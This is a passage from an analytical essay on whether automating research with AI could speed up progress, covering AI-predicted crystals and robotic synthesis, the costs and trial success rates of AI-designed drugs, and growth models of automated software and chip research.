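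Decades of experiments had produced about 20,000 crystals that are stable by this definition, and earlier calculations had raised the number to 48,000. The GNoME paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, added 381,000, which brought the total to 421,000. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the predictions are often right. But those laboratories did not need GNoME to make the structures.

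The number of stable crystals corresponds to N in the search models, not to A. If every stable crystal were a random draw from a Pareto distribution with θ = 3.1, going from 48,000 to 421,000 crystals would double the best quality on the list. If the distribution had an exponential tail instead, the best quality would rise by 20 percent. GNoME's count is not enough to tell which distribution is closer, because a stable crystal is only a candidate until someone makes it and measures whether it conducts, stores charge or does anything else useful. The GNoME paper screened its list for promising battery materials, but only by calculation.

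### The A-Lab and its corrected count

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates the next step. Software trained on published recipes picks the starting powders and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and X-ray the product, and other software identifies the compounds from the X-ray pattern. If the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposes a different recipe.

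*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported in its original abstract 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other scientists disputed the compounds' identification and novelty, and one critique concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, Chemistry World reported. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns and rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand.

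The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 successes among 57 targets, with 4 inconclusive results and 17 failures. "New" now means that the targets were not in the training data of the laboratory's software, and not necessarily that they were new to science. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeats the uncorrected figure of 41 new compounds.

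Calculations place every atom at a fixed position, but in a real crystal two similar metals may be scattered at random over the same positions. Szymanski and colleagues count either the ordered or the disordered version as a success. A target that looks new in the database can therefore turn out, once made, to be a disordered compound that chemists already knew.

The experiment still shows that robots can do much of the work of making inorganic powders. They tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30 percent produced their target. Recipes learned from published human work produced 30 of the 36 targets that were made. The algorithm that learns from failed attempts improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the first recipes had not produced at all.

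Eleven of the 17 failures happened because the reactions were too slow, which the stability calculations don't account for, and three probably because the calculations were wrong. All the targets were calculated to be stable or nearly so, and among them Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between calculated stability and whether the lab could make the compound. So the calculations could narrow the list to plausible candidates but could not rank them. People were still needed to regrind powders by hand and heat them further, which produced two of the failed compounds, and to find the four doubtful identifications.

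At 36 compounds in 17 days, one A-Lab would need nearly 500 years to make all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals. An economy could build a thousand such laboratories, so synthesis need not remain a fixed bottleneck, as the supply of researchers can. But simulation increased the number of candidates about ninefold with computing alone, while synthesizing more of them requires furnaces, powders and robots. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also places the constraint at testing, and calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for science funders.

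### From a sample to a product

Some autonomous laboratories measure how well a material works as well as whether it exists. AMANDA, which Christoph Brabec and colleagues presented in 2021, includes a production line that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices per working day, at first mainly organic solar cells. The same group's SPINBOT varied ten settings in the preparation of solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals, and reached efficiencies above 23 percent. Measures of performance like these are closer to A in the growth models than a count of crystals is. But the results come from tuning the preparation of a known family of materials, and the efficiency of solar cells has an upper limit.

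Nobody has reliable evidence on how much AI raises the output of materials scientists in companies. In November 2024, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Aidan Toner-Rodgers's working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It claimed that AI had helped 1,018 scientists at a large American firm discover 44 percent more materials and file 39 percent more patents. MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, disowned the paper in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data. Neither the paper nor estimates of AI's effect on research that rely on it are reliable evidence.

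Neither GNoME nor the A-Lab has reported a crystal that went into a product. That is weak evidence against them, because new materials typically take 10 to 20 years of research to reach the market, according to a 2018 article that Agrawal and colleagues cite. At that pace, even a very useful crystal from GNoME's 2023 list would not be on sale before 2033.

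## Drug discovery by simulation

Drug companies can also simulate candidates faster than they can test them, but the records of later tests are much better for drugs than for crystals. Every new drug goes through the same series of trials in people, and the industry publishes the share that passes each stage. Researchers can use these records to estimate how much of a drug's cost and development time cheap computation could remove.

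### From target to approval

Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They look for compounds that bind to it, and chemists modify the best ones until one is good enough to become a candidate. Companies then test the candidate in animals and, if it seems safe, in people. In Phase 1, doctors give it to 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

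Companies disclose little about what each stage costs, so the years, costs and animal-test success rate in the table come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. Costs have risen since then, so the proportions are more reliable than the dollar amounts. The trial success rates are industry averages from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* cites the same averages for the first two phases.

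| Stage | Years | Cost per project | Share that pass | Effect of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery, up to a candidate | 4.5 | $18 million, including failed attempts | – | Large |
| Animal tests | 1 | $5 million | 69% | Some prediction of toxicity, but the tests still take months |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $15 million | 52% | Possibly fewer failures, but the trial waits on volunteers |
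| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $40 million | 29% | No clear effect yet, and the trial waits on patients |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | $150 million | 58% | No clear effect yet, and the trial waits on patients |
| Review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | Waits on the regulator |

The stages add up to 13.5 years, and about 8 percent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites the FDA's guide for pass rates of about 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent in the three phases, or about 6 percent overall. Cancer drugs fail more often than most. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of them pass all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average.

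Software now helps at every step of early discovery. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict a protein's shape from its sequence, so chemists can see where a drug might bind. In virtual screening, a program ranks existing compounds by how likely they are to work. In generative design, a model proposes molecules that nobody has made.

Virtual screening helped researchers find the Chinese COVID-19 drug Mprosevir. According to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, researchers at Westlake University used a laboratory method to search 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active in tests.

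Early drug discovery has sped up, but companies' figures for the speed-up mix several causes. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average to nominate a drug candidate, against an industry norm of 2.5 to 4 years. Its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, put the norm at about four and a half years in City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026). He said that doing the research in China saves about two of those years, and that adding AI brings the total down to 9 to 12 months. By that account, more than half of the time saved comes from using laboratories and staff in China.

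Clinical trials have changed much less. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, warned in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that too many drug candidates will reach trials, where companies already struggle to find enough patients. AI could help find patients, but the early evidence is mixed. Heffernan describes a randomized test on 355 cancer patients' charts in which staff with an AI language model judged trial eligibility more accurately than staff without one (76.5 against 71.1 percent). Both groups took about the same time, 37.4 and 37.8 minutes per chart.

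### Fewer drugs per research dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named the long decline in the yield of drug research Eroom's law ("Moore" spelt backwards). Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the total decline at about 80-fold.

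The yield appears to have kept falling after that, but more slowly. The average research cost of a new drug rose 43 percent between 2009 and 2018, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. Under Eroom's law, it would have doubled over those nine years.

Estimates of the current cost per approved drug differ by a factor of two. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares the two best-known. Wouters and colleagues used public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and estimated a mean of $1.3 billion. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and estimated about $2.8 billion. Both figures include the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. This makes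 up a third to a half of such totals. Eroom's law leaves it out, and on that basis a billion dollars buys somewhere between half a drug and one and a half drugs.

Rising wages account for part of the decline. Trials need many hours of work by doctors and nurses, whose pay rises with pay elsewhere even if trials become no more efficient. The economist William Baumol called this pattern "cost disease", and *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* starts from it. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages, which helps to explain why they found a fall of only 3.5 percent a year, compared with the 7.4 percent a year implied by a halving every nine years.

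A common explanation for the rest is that companies found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, are sceptical, partly because people often infer that the remaining drugs are harder to find from the same decline they want to explain. They point to the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which each good drug on the market lowers the value of undiscovered ones without making them harder to find. The distinction matters little for growth theory, however, because in the search models research also gets harder as the record gets harder to beat.

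Scannell and Bosley's own suggested explanation is that diseases whose laboratory tests accurately predicted a drug's effect in patients got good drugs, so research moved on to diseases whose tests predict poorly. A small loss of accuracy can cancel out a very large gain in testing speed. Suppose a laboratory picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 compounds, and the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the compounds' true effects in patients. If both are normally distributed, the chosen compound is on average 1.3 standard deviations better than a random one. At a correlation of 0.5, the average gain is 1.6 standard deviations. To do as well with the weaker test, the laboratory would have to score more than 20 times as many compounds.

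### AI-designed drugs in trials

If simulation predicted effects in patients better, AI-designed drugs would pass Phase 2 more often. The three rows below compare the evidence. The last column is the product of the two pass rates.

| Drugs | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| AI-discovered, to 2023 | 87% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) | 35% |
| AI-enabled, to March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |

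The middle row comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the projects of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that they found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment data firm PitchBook extrapolated from early results of this kind that the overall chance of approval might rise from about 8 to 18 percent. But the Phase 2 sample is very small. Four successes in ten completed programmes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 17 and 69 percent.

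The last row comes from Heffernan's summary of an analysis of 129 drugs in the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, and it leads to a very different conclusion. AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1 more often than average and Phase 2 less often, so the share passing both was the same as for the industry. Cancer drugs made up 57 percent of the group, which probably lowers its Phase 2 rate somewhat. By contrast, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman reported that 45 percent of 46 AI-enabled Phase 2 programmes moved forward, but about half of the 46 were still running.

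*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the better results in Phase 1. Phase 1 mostly concerns properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs it, and software has become good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Success in Phase 2 depends on biology, specifically whether acting on the target helps patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites another possible explanation, that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI.

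Rentosertib is the best test so far of a drug target chosen by AI. Insilico's software picked both the protein TNIK and the molecule that blocks it, to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that no current drug reverses. Going from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks.

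The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72 and 83 percent of patients on the drug had an adverse event, against 71 percent on placebo. Lung capacity, a secondary measure, rose by 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The difference of 119 millilitres is encouraging, but these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the published confidence intervals imply that the true difference could plausibly be anything from about −11 to 248. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 with about 320 patients, who will each take the drug or a placebo for a year. AIAIAI.FYI expects the main results in October 2029, so the trial would take about twice as long as all of early discovery did.

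Several other AI-designed drugs have already failed. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) counts DSP-1181 among them, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that in January 2020 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers dropped it two years later. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did not relieve itch or inflammation in a trial of 91 adults. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS also failed in an early trial. Recursion stopped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after its long-term results looked no different from the natural course of the disease. Most of these drugs were safe enough but did not work. Schrödinger's leukaemia drug SGR-2921 is an exception, which the company abandoned after it was thought to have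 contributed to two deaths in Phase 1.

Whether any AI-designed drug has won approval depends on the definition. Mprosevir received conditional approval in China in September 2026. That month, the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug that Relay Therapeutics discovered using laboratory experiments and computation, including machine learning. In November, AIAIAI.FYI still counted no FDA approvals of AI-discovered drugs. The next decision, on Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, is due in early 2027. Takeda (2026) reported that in two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo and about 30 percent on an existing pill. Nimbus Therapeutics found zasocitinib by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning, but the company's head of research rejects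 the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound from 2020.

Lirafugratinib and zasocitinib both act on proteins that earlier drugs had shown to be good targets. Their success shows that computation can produce better molecules, but it is little evidence of whether AI can choose targets. These results are also dated, because drugs now in Phase 2 or 3 were designed with software several years older and less capable than today's.

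### Free discovery or better odds

The stage figures show what either improvement would be worth. At the industry's success rates, one approval requires 1.9 drugs in Phase 3, 6.5 in Phase 2, 12.6 in Phase 1 and 18.2 candidates in animal tests. Multiplying the number at each stage by the cost per candidate and adding the results gives $1.2 billion per approved drug, of which early discovery accounts for $328 million, or 27 percent.

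Assuming that companies spend each stage's money halfway through the stage and that investors require a 10 percent annual return, adding the cost of capital brings the total to $2.4 billion, between Wouters's and DiMasi's estimates. Trials and review account for 51 percent of it, in line with the 50 to 58 percent that *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs* gives for development. The last column of the table assumes 60 people in a Phase 1 trial, 200 in Phase 2 and 1,650 in Phase 3.

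| Case | Spending per approved drug | Including cost of capital | Years | Trial participants per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry averages | $1.20 billion | $2.39 billion | 13.5 | 5,200 |
| Early discovery free and instant | $0.87 billion | $1.43 billion | 9 | 5,200 |
| Phase 2 success of 45% | $0.89 billion | $1.69 billion | 13.5 | 4,500 |
| Phase 2 success of 58% | $0.76 billion | $1.40 billion | 13.5 | 4,200 |
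| Free discovery and 58% | $0.60 billion | $0.92 billion | 9 | 4,200 |

Free and instant discovery would cut spending by 27 percent, or 40 percent with the cost of capital, and bring each drug to market four and a half years sooner. A higher success rate in Phase 2 also saves money, because less is spent on failed drugs, including the earlier work on them, for each success. The same savings would require the Phase 2 success rate to rise from 29 to about 47 percent, or to 56 percent with the cost of capital. The most optimistic estimate for AI-enabled drugs is 45 percent.

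Free discovery and a doubled Phase 2 success rate are similar on cost, and free discovery is clearly better on time. But free discovery doesn't reduce the number of patients each new drug requires. On an unchanged budget, it would let companies bring 38 percent more drugs to market, though they would need 38 percent more trial participants. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would bring 57 percent more drugs to market with 26 percent more participants. If patients are as scarce as Vert suggests, the Phase 2 success rate matters more.

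The cost of an approval also depends on when drugs fail. At the pass rates in the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* analysis, 77.8 percent in Phase 1 and 19.5 percent in Phase 2, one approval would cost about 10 percent more than at the industry's rates, if early discovery cost the same. The same share of candidates fails overall, but more of them fail after an expensive Phase 2 trial.

### How far automation can reach

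If machines took over all of early discovery, their share of drug research spending, f_A, would be about 27 percent. Machines cannot stand in for patients, so as long as every new drug still needs trials, the elasticity of substitution between discovery and trials is close to zero. The yield per dollar would then rise by at most 38 percent, however cheap computing becomes. Rising costs would cancel that gain in about four years at the pace of Eroom's law, or in about eight at the slower pace of 2009 to 2018. Free discovery and a doubled Phase 2 success rate would together double the yield, a gain that Eroom's law would cancel in nine years.

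Even if perfect prediction made discovery free and every candidate succeed, a company would still pay for one set of animal tests, one trial in each phase and one review, about $250 million per drug. Each dollar would then produce nearly five times as many drugs as today, a huge benefit to patients. But that gain would be gone in 20 years if drugs per dollar fell at the rate of Eroom's law, and in about 40 at the slower recent rate.

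Automation can therefore outpace rising difficulty for a decade or more, but it can do so permanently only if it extends to the trials. Some trials are naturally quick. Mprosevir took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its trials, probably in part because a mild case of COVID-19 lasts days. Patients with lung scarring, however, have to take rentosertib for a year before doctors can judge whether it works. For slow diseases, machines would have to predict a drug's effect well enough for regulators to accept simulated patients in place of some real ones.

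Better prediction could do more than these figures suggest, because they are based on costs continuing to rise whatever happens in the laboratory. If Scannell and Bosley are right that much of the decline came from tests that predict poorly, models that predicted well for the hard diseases would slow that rise. Such an improvement would appear in Phase 2 results, which so far do not clearly show one.

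## Software and chip research

Researchers can test new AI software on the same computers that will run it, while new drugs have to wait for trials in patients. Advances in software and chips also feed back into research more directly than a new drug or crystal does, because better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, and better chips allow more of them to run for the same money. If machines ever push an economy past the threshold for explosive growth, software and chip research are the most likely places for it to start.

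Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers on its present computers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day, and an AI system generates about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

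Automation has gone further in software and chip research than in materials or drugs. By Anthropic's own count, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Improvements feed back into research faster in software than in chips, because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, while a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction.

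### A condition with four terms

The one-sector model had a single kind of research. Davidson and colleagues separate software, S, from chip technology, H, and from the productivity of everything else, A. Let S be the work an AI does per computation, H the computations that a dollar's worth of chips performs, and K the money invested in chips. The number of machine workers, M, is then proportional to the product of the three:

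M = S H K

Suppose the population is constant and λ is 1. If machines do a fraction f_S of software research, 1 percent more machine workers raise software research input by f_S percent. In balance, that supports software that is f_S/β_S percent better, where β_S is research difficulty in software. Chips and general productivity work the same way:

g_S = f_S g_M/β_S, g_H = f_H g_M/β_H, g_A = f_A g_M/β_A

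Capital grows as fast as output, which rises with general productivity and with the production tasks that machines take over from people, f_Y. That gives g_K = g_A/(1 − α) + f_Y g_M. Adding up the growth of S, H and K shows how much new machine labour each 1 percent of machine labour generates, and growth is explosive if the total is above 1:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The software and chip terms are strong because advances in software and chips add machine workers directly. General research must first raise output, which can then be spent on chips. If neither software nor chip research is automated, the condition is the same as in the one-sector model.

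With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, full automation would contribute 1 for production, 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.54 for general research. These sum to 7.54, so growth becomes explosive once machines do 1/7.54, or 13 percent, of the tasks in all four. The threshold is 17 percent if only software and chips are automated, and 20 percent if only chips are. Davidson and colleagues give these same thresholds. If only software is automated, full automation would only just reach the threshold.

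The low thresholds come almost entirely from the chip figure. With β_H at 0.2, which Bloom and colleagues derived from transistor density, 1 percent more research supports 5 percent better chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, points out that such estimates count every input to chip research. If people's work is 60 percent of the input, 1 percent more researchers alone would bring only 3 percent better chips. Separately, if users gain only half as much as density suggests, the 5 percent falls to 2.5 percent.

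| β_H | Threshold, chips alone | Threshold, software and chips | Threshold, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 20% |

Another reason for caution is that growth has not accelerated, even though chip designers have long used computers to design the next generation of computers. If those computers had done a fifth of the work, growth should already have started to accelerate. Either their share was smaller, or σ in chip research is below 1, a case the condition above does not cover.

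Forethought adds up the returns from the separate loops in the same way. It estimates that, after full automation, progress would have about a 50 percent chance of accelerating with the software loop alone, 75 percent with chip technology as well, and 90 percent if robots also build the chips. These estimates are judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

### A singularity within six years

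Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. If machines do all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, the model economy reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

At the values above, the four terms add up to 1.33 in this scenario, and software accounts for 1 of that. With β_S at 1 and software research fully automated, the growth rate of software is proportional to HK, the available computing power. On a fixed stock of chips, software would improve by the same percentage every year. Growth explodes because the small amount of automation elsewhere makes computing power grow as well.

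The result holds as long as β_S is below about 1.5, because the other sectors contribute 0.33 and software has to supply the remaining 0.67. It also depends on how much of the research is automated. If machines did 26 percent of software research, the supervised share at Anthropic, and 5 percent of research elsewhere, the terms would add up to 0.59. They would reach 1 if machines did 67 percent of software research.

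The condition does not include construction times, though chip factories take years to build. Feedback through software could therefore act much sooner than feedback through chips and output, so β_S matters most for timing.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Most studies report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research and write as r. If r is 2, doubling the research input doubles software efficiency twice. With λ = 1, r is 1/β_S. Fully automated software research on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

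Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the ratio for chess engines in 2024 and found 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Chess is convenient to study because ratings track the strength of the programs over time, whereas for most AI software researchers have only an average rate of progress. But chess engines are narrow programs, and their history may be a poor guide to language models.

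Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied AI directly. They measured research input by the number of published papers in each field and compared it with how fast the computing needed for a given result had fallen. Their central estimates are above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also estimated a figure above 1, after adjusting for gains in capability and for limited computing power.

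| Estimate | Field | r | Range | β_S at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |

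Only one range is entirely above 1, and it relies on paper counts, which are a poor measure of research. For example, important ideas in language models came from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses them. The separate estimates of λ and β are also implausible. λ averages 1.40 across the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is still usable even though the individual estimates are not.

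Tadepalli's newer estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at AI companies. Efficiency here means the work an AI does per unit of computing, which is S in the condition. Most other estimates measure the computing needed to train a model, which does not translate directly into a number of researchers. Efficiency grew by about 0.92 a year in logarithms, or 2.5-fold, and staff by about 0.86, or 2.4-fold, so the ratio is 1.07.

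But staff is only one of the inputs. OpenAI's spending on computing grew by about 1.3 a year in logarithms over the same period, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of the cost of AI research. With that weighting, research input grew by about 1.15 a year, and r falls to 0.80. With Ho and Whitfill's faster figure for software progress, 1.1 a year, r is 0.96. Staff counts also leave out the work that AI already does at these companies, so the true r could be lower still. It could also be higher, because university research probably grew more slowly than research at the companies, and most estimates ignore gains made after a model's initial training.

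The evidence therefore puts r near 1 but doesn't show whether it is above or below. If r is above 1, how fast progress would accelerate depends on how far above. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives r = 1.39, and calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. Their calculation uses an implausible λ of 1.40. With λ = 1 and the same r, it would take about 23 months.

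### Capability as a second requirement

A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never match an excellent one, so Tadepalli sets two conditions for an explosion driven by software alone. First, each unit of computing has to do more work, and the r of 1.07 relates to this condition. Second, AI has to keep taking over tasks that only people can do now, fast enough to outpace bottlenecks. This is the requirement for γ discussed earlier for research tasks left to people.

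Tadepalli measures how fast AI is taking over research tasks with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and better software accounts for about 46 percent of the growth. Tadepalli combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and finds that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. At σ = 0.61, the human share of tasks has to shrink by 0.39 percent for every 1 percent of extra research input, and the central estimate is that it shrinks by 1.35 percent.

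Capability therefore looks like the easier requirement, but the calculation rests on 96 test tasks whose lengths may not resemble those of real research. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws, a share he does not treat as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome. Tadepalli also assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments never slows research.

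### How much AI research spends on machines

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the idea production function for two computer-vision tasks. For 151 models published between 2012 and 2021, they recorded the computing used and inferred each team's skills from its members' publications. Their estimates imply that a competitive firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research is now. In 2020, universities spent about 6 percent of their research budgets in those fields on equipment and software.

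Research that relies more on machines benefits more from investment. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if deep learning spread through all American research, productivity would grow at 1.7 to 2 times its average rate over the past 70 years.

That gain depends on generous assumptions. In their illustrative case, β is 0.5, and the exponent on researchers stays at 0.4 while the exponent on machines rises. If machines' share of research cost rises from 6 to 30 percent, long-run productivity growth almost doubles, from 0.90n to 1.74n, where n is population growth. In their model, productivity multiplies only labour, and the national estimate of β for that kind of model is about 1.9. With that value and λ held at 1, the same change raises growth by 15 percent, from 0.54n to 0.63n.

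The share is already far higher in AI companies. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts computing at 59 percent. Ho and Whitfill's figure of two thirds is the average of this share and an adjusted one of about 75 percent, which counts only research staff but includes their equity pay and a broader range of research spending. Such a large share helps growth as long as companies can keep buying chips. With a fixed stock of chips, even an unlimited supply of automated researchers would add to only a third of the research input.

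### Experiments need chips too

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 1, a two-thirds share for computing divides the returns from extra researchers by three. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1, including the one for language models, which drops from 1.89 to 0.63. If the elasticity is below 1, computing eventually limits research completely, and software progress can become explosive on its own only if β is negative, meaning research gets easier as software improves.

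*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean researchers could easily replace computing. But models also got bigger, so an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

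The two answers have opposite implications, and the data are too thin to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, many of the wages are estimates, and the elasticity of zero comes partly from an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, which makes the number of possible full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, regardless of prices. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

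A mild bottleneck would still allow a large speed-up. In the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That figure is consistent with a computing share of one half. With a share of two thirds, progress would be about eight times as fast.

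A shortage of computing matters less once chips also improve, because experiments then get cheaper. The several-sector condition can be used to calculate how much less. Suppose machines do all the researchers' work in software, β_S is 1, and computing makes up two thirds of the research input. Every 1 percent of extra computing power then supports 1.5 percent better software and 2.5 percent more machine labour. Growth explodes if machines do more than 6.1 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors, just above the 5 percent in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. If automating software research added nothing, the threshold in the other sectors would be 15 percent.

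Those low figures again rely on a β_H of 0.2. They also apply to a slower process, since the feedback would have to run through chip design, factories and investment. The case for an explosion within a few years therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but others hold only at large scale.

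### Too many researchers at once

More automated researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time. Standard equations assume they always can, so each doubling of researchers raises research output by the same percentage. Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, instead puts a ceiling on useful research effort at any moment, because of the limits on dividing and coordinating work described earlier.

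AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. First, many experiments have steps that must be done in order, and more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them. A large training run can take three months or longer. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is hard for copies of one system because they share the same blind spots. But copies can exchange code and notes instantly and don't need years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people.

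After that gain, progress depends on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling, the number of researchers that can usefully work at once, rises in proportion to S^p, while the number that the chips can run rises in proportion to S. In the table, r = 1.39, λ = 1, the ceiling applies from the start, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume.

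| Ceiling (p) | Software progress after full automation |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Ten times as fast after 23 months |
| 0.85 | Ten times as fast after about four years |
| 0.72 | Steady |
| Below 0.72 | Slows down |

Nobody has measured p. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing that rely only on past growth rates. Because of the ceiling, an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that software alone would produce an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules that out.

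## How to test the theories once research is automated

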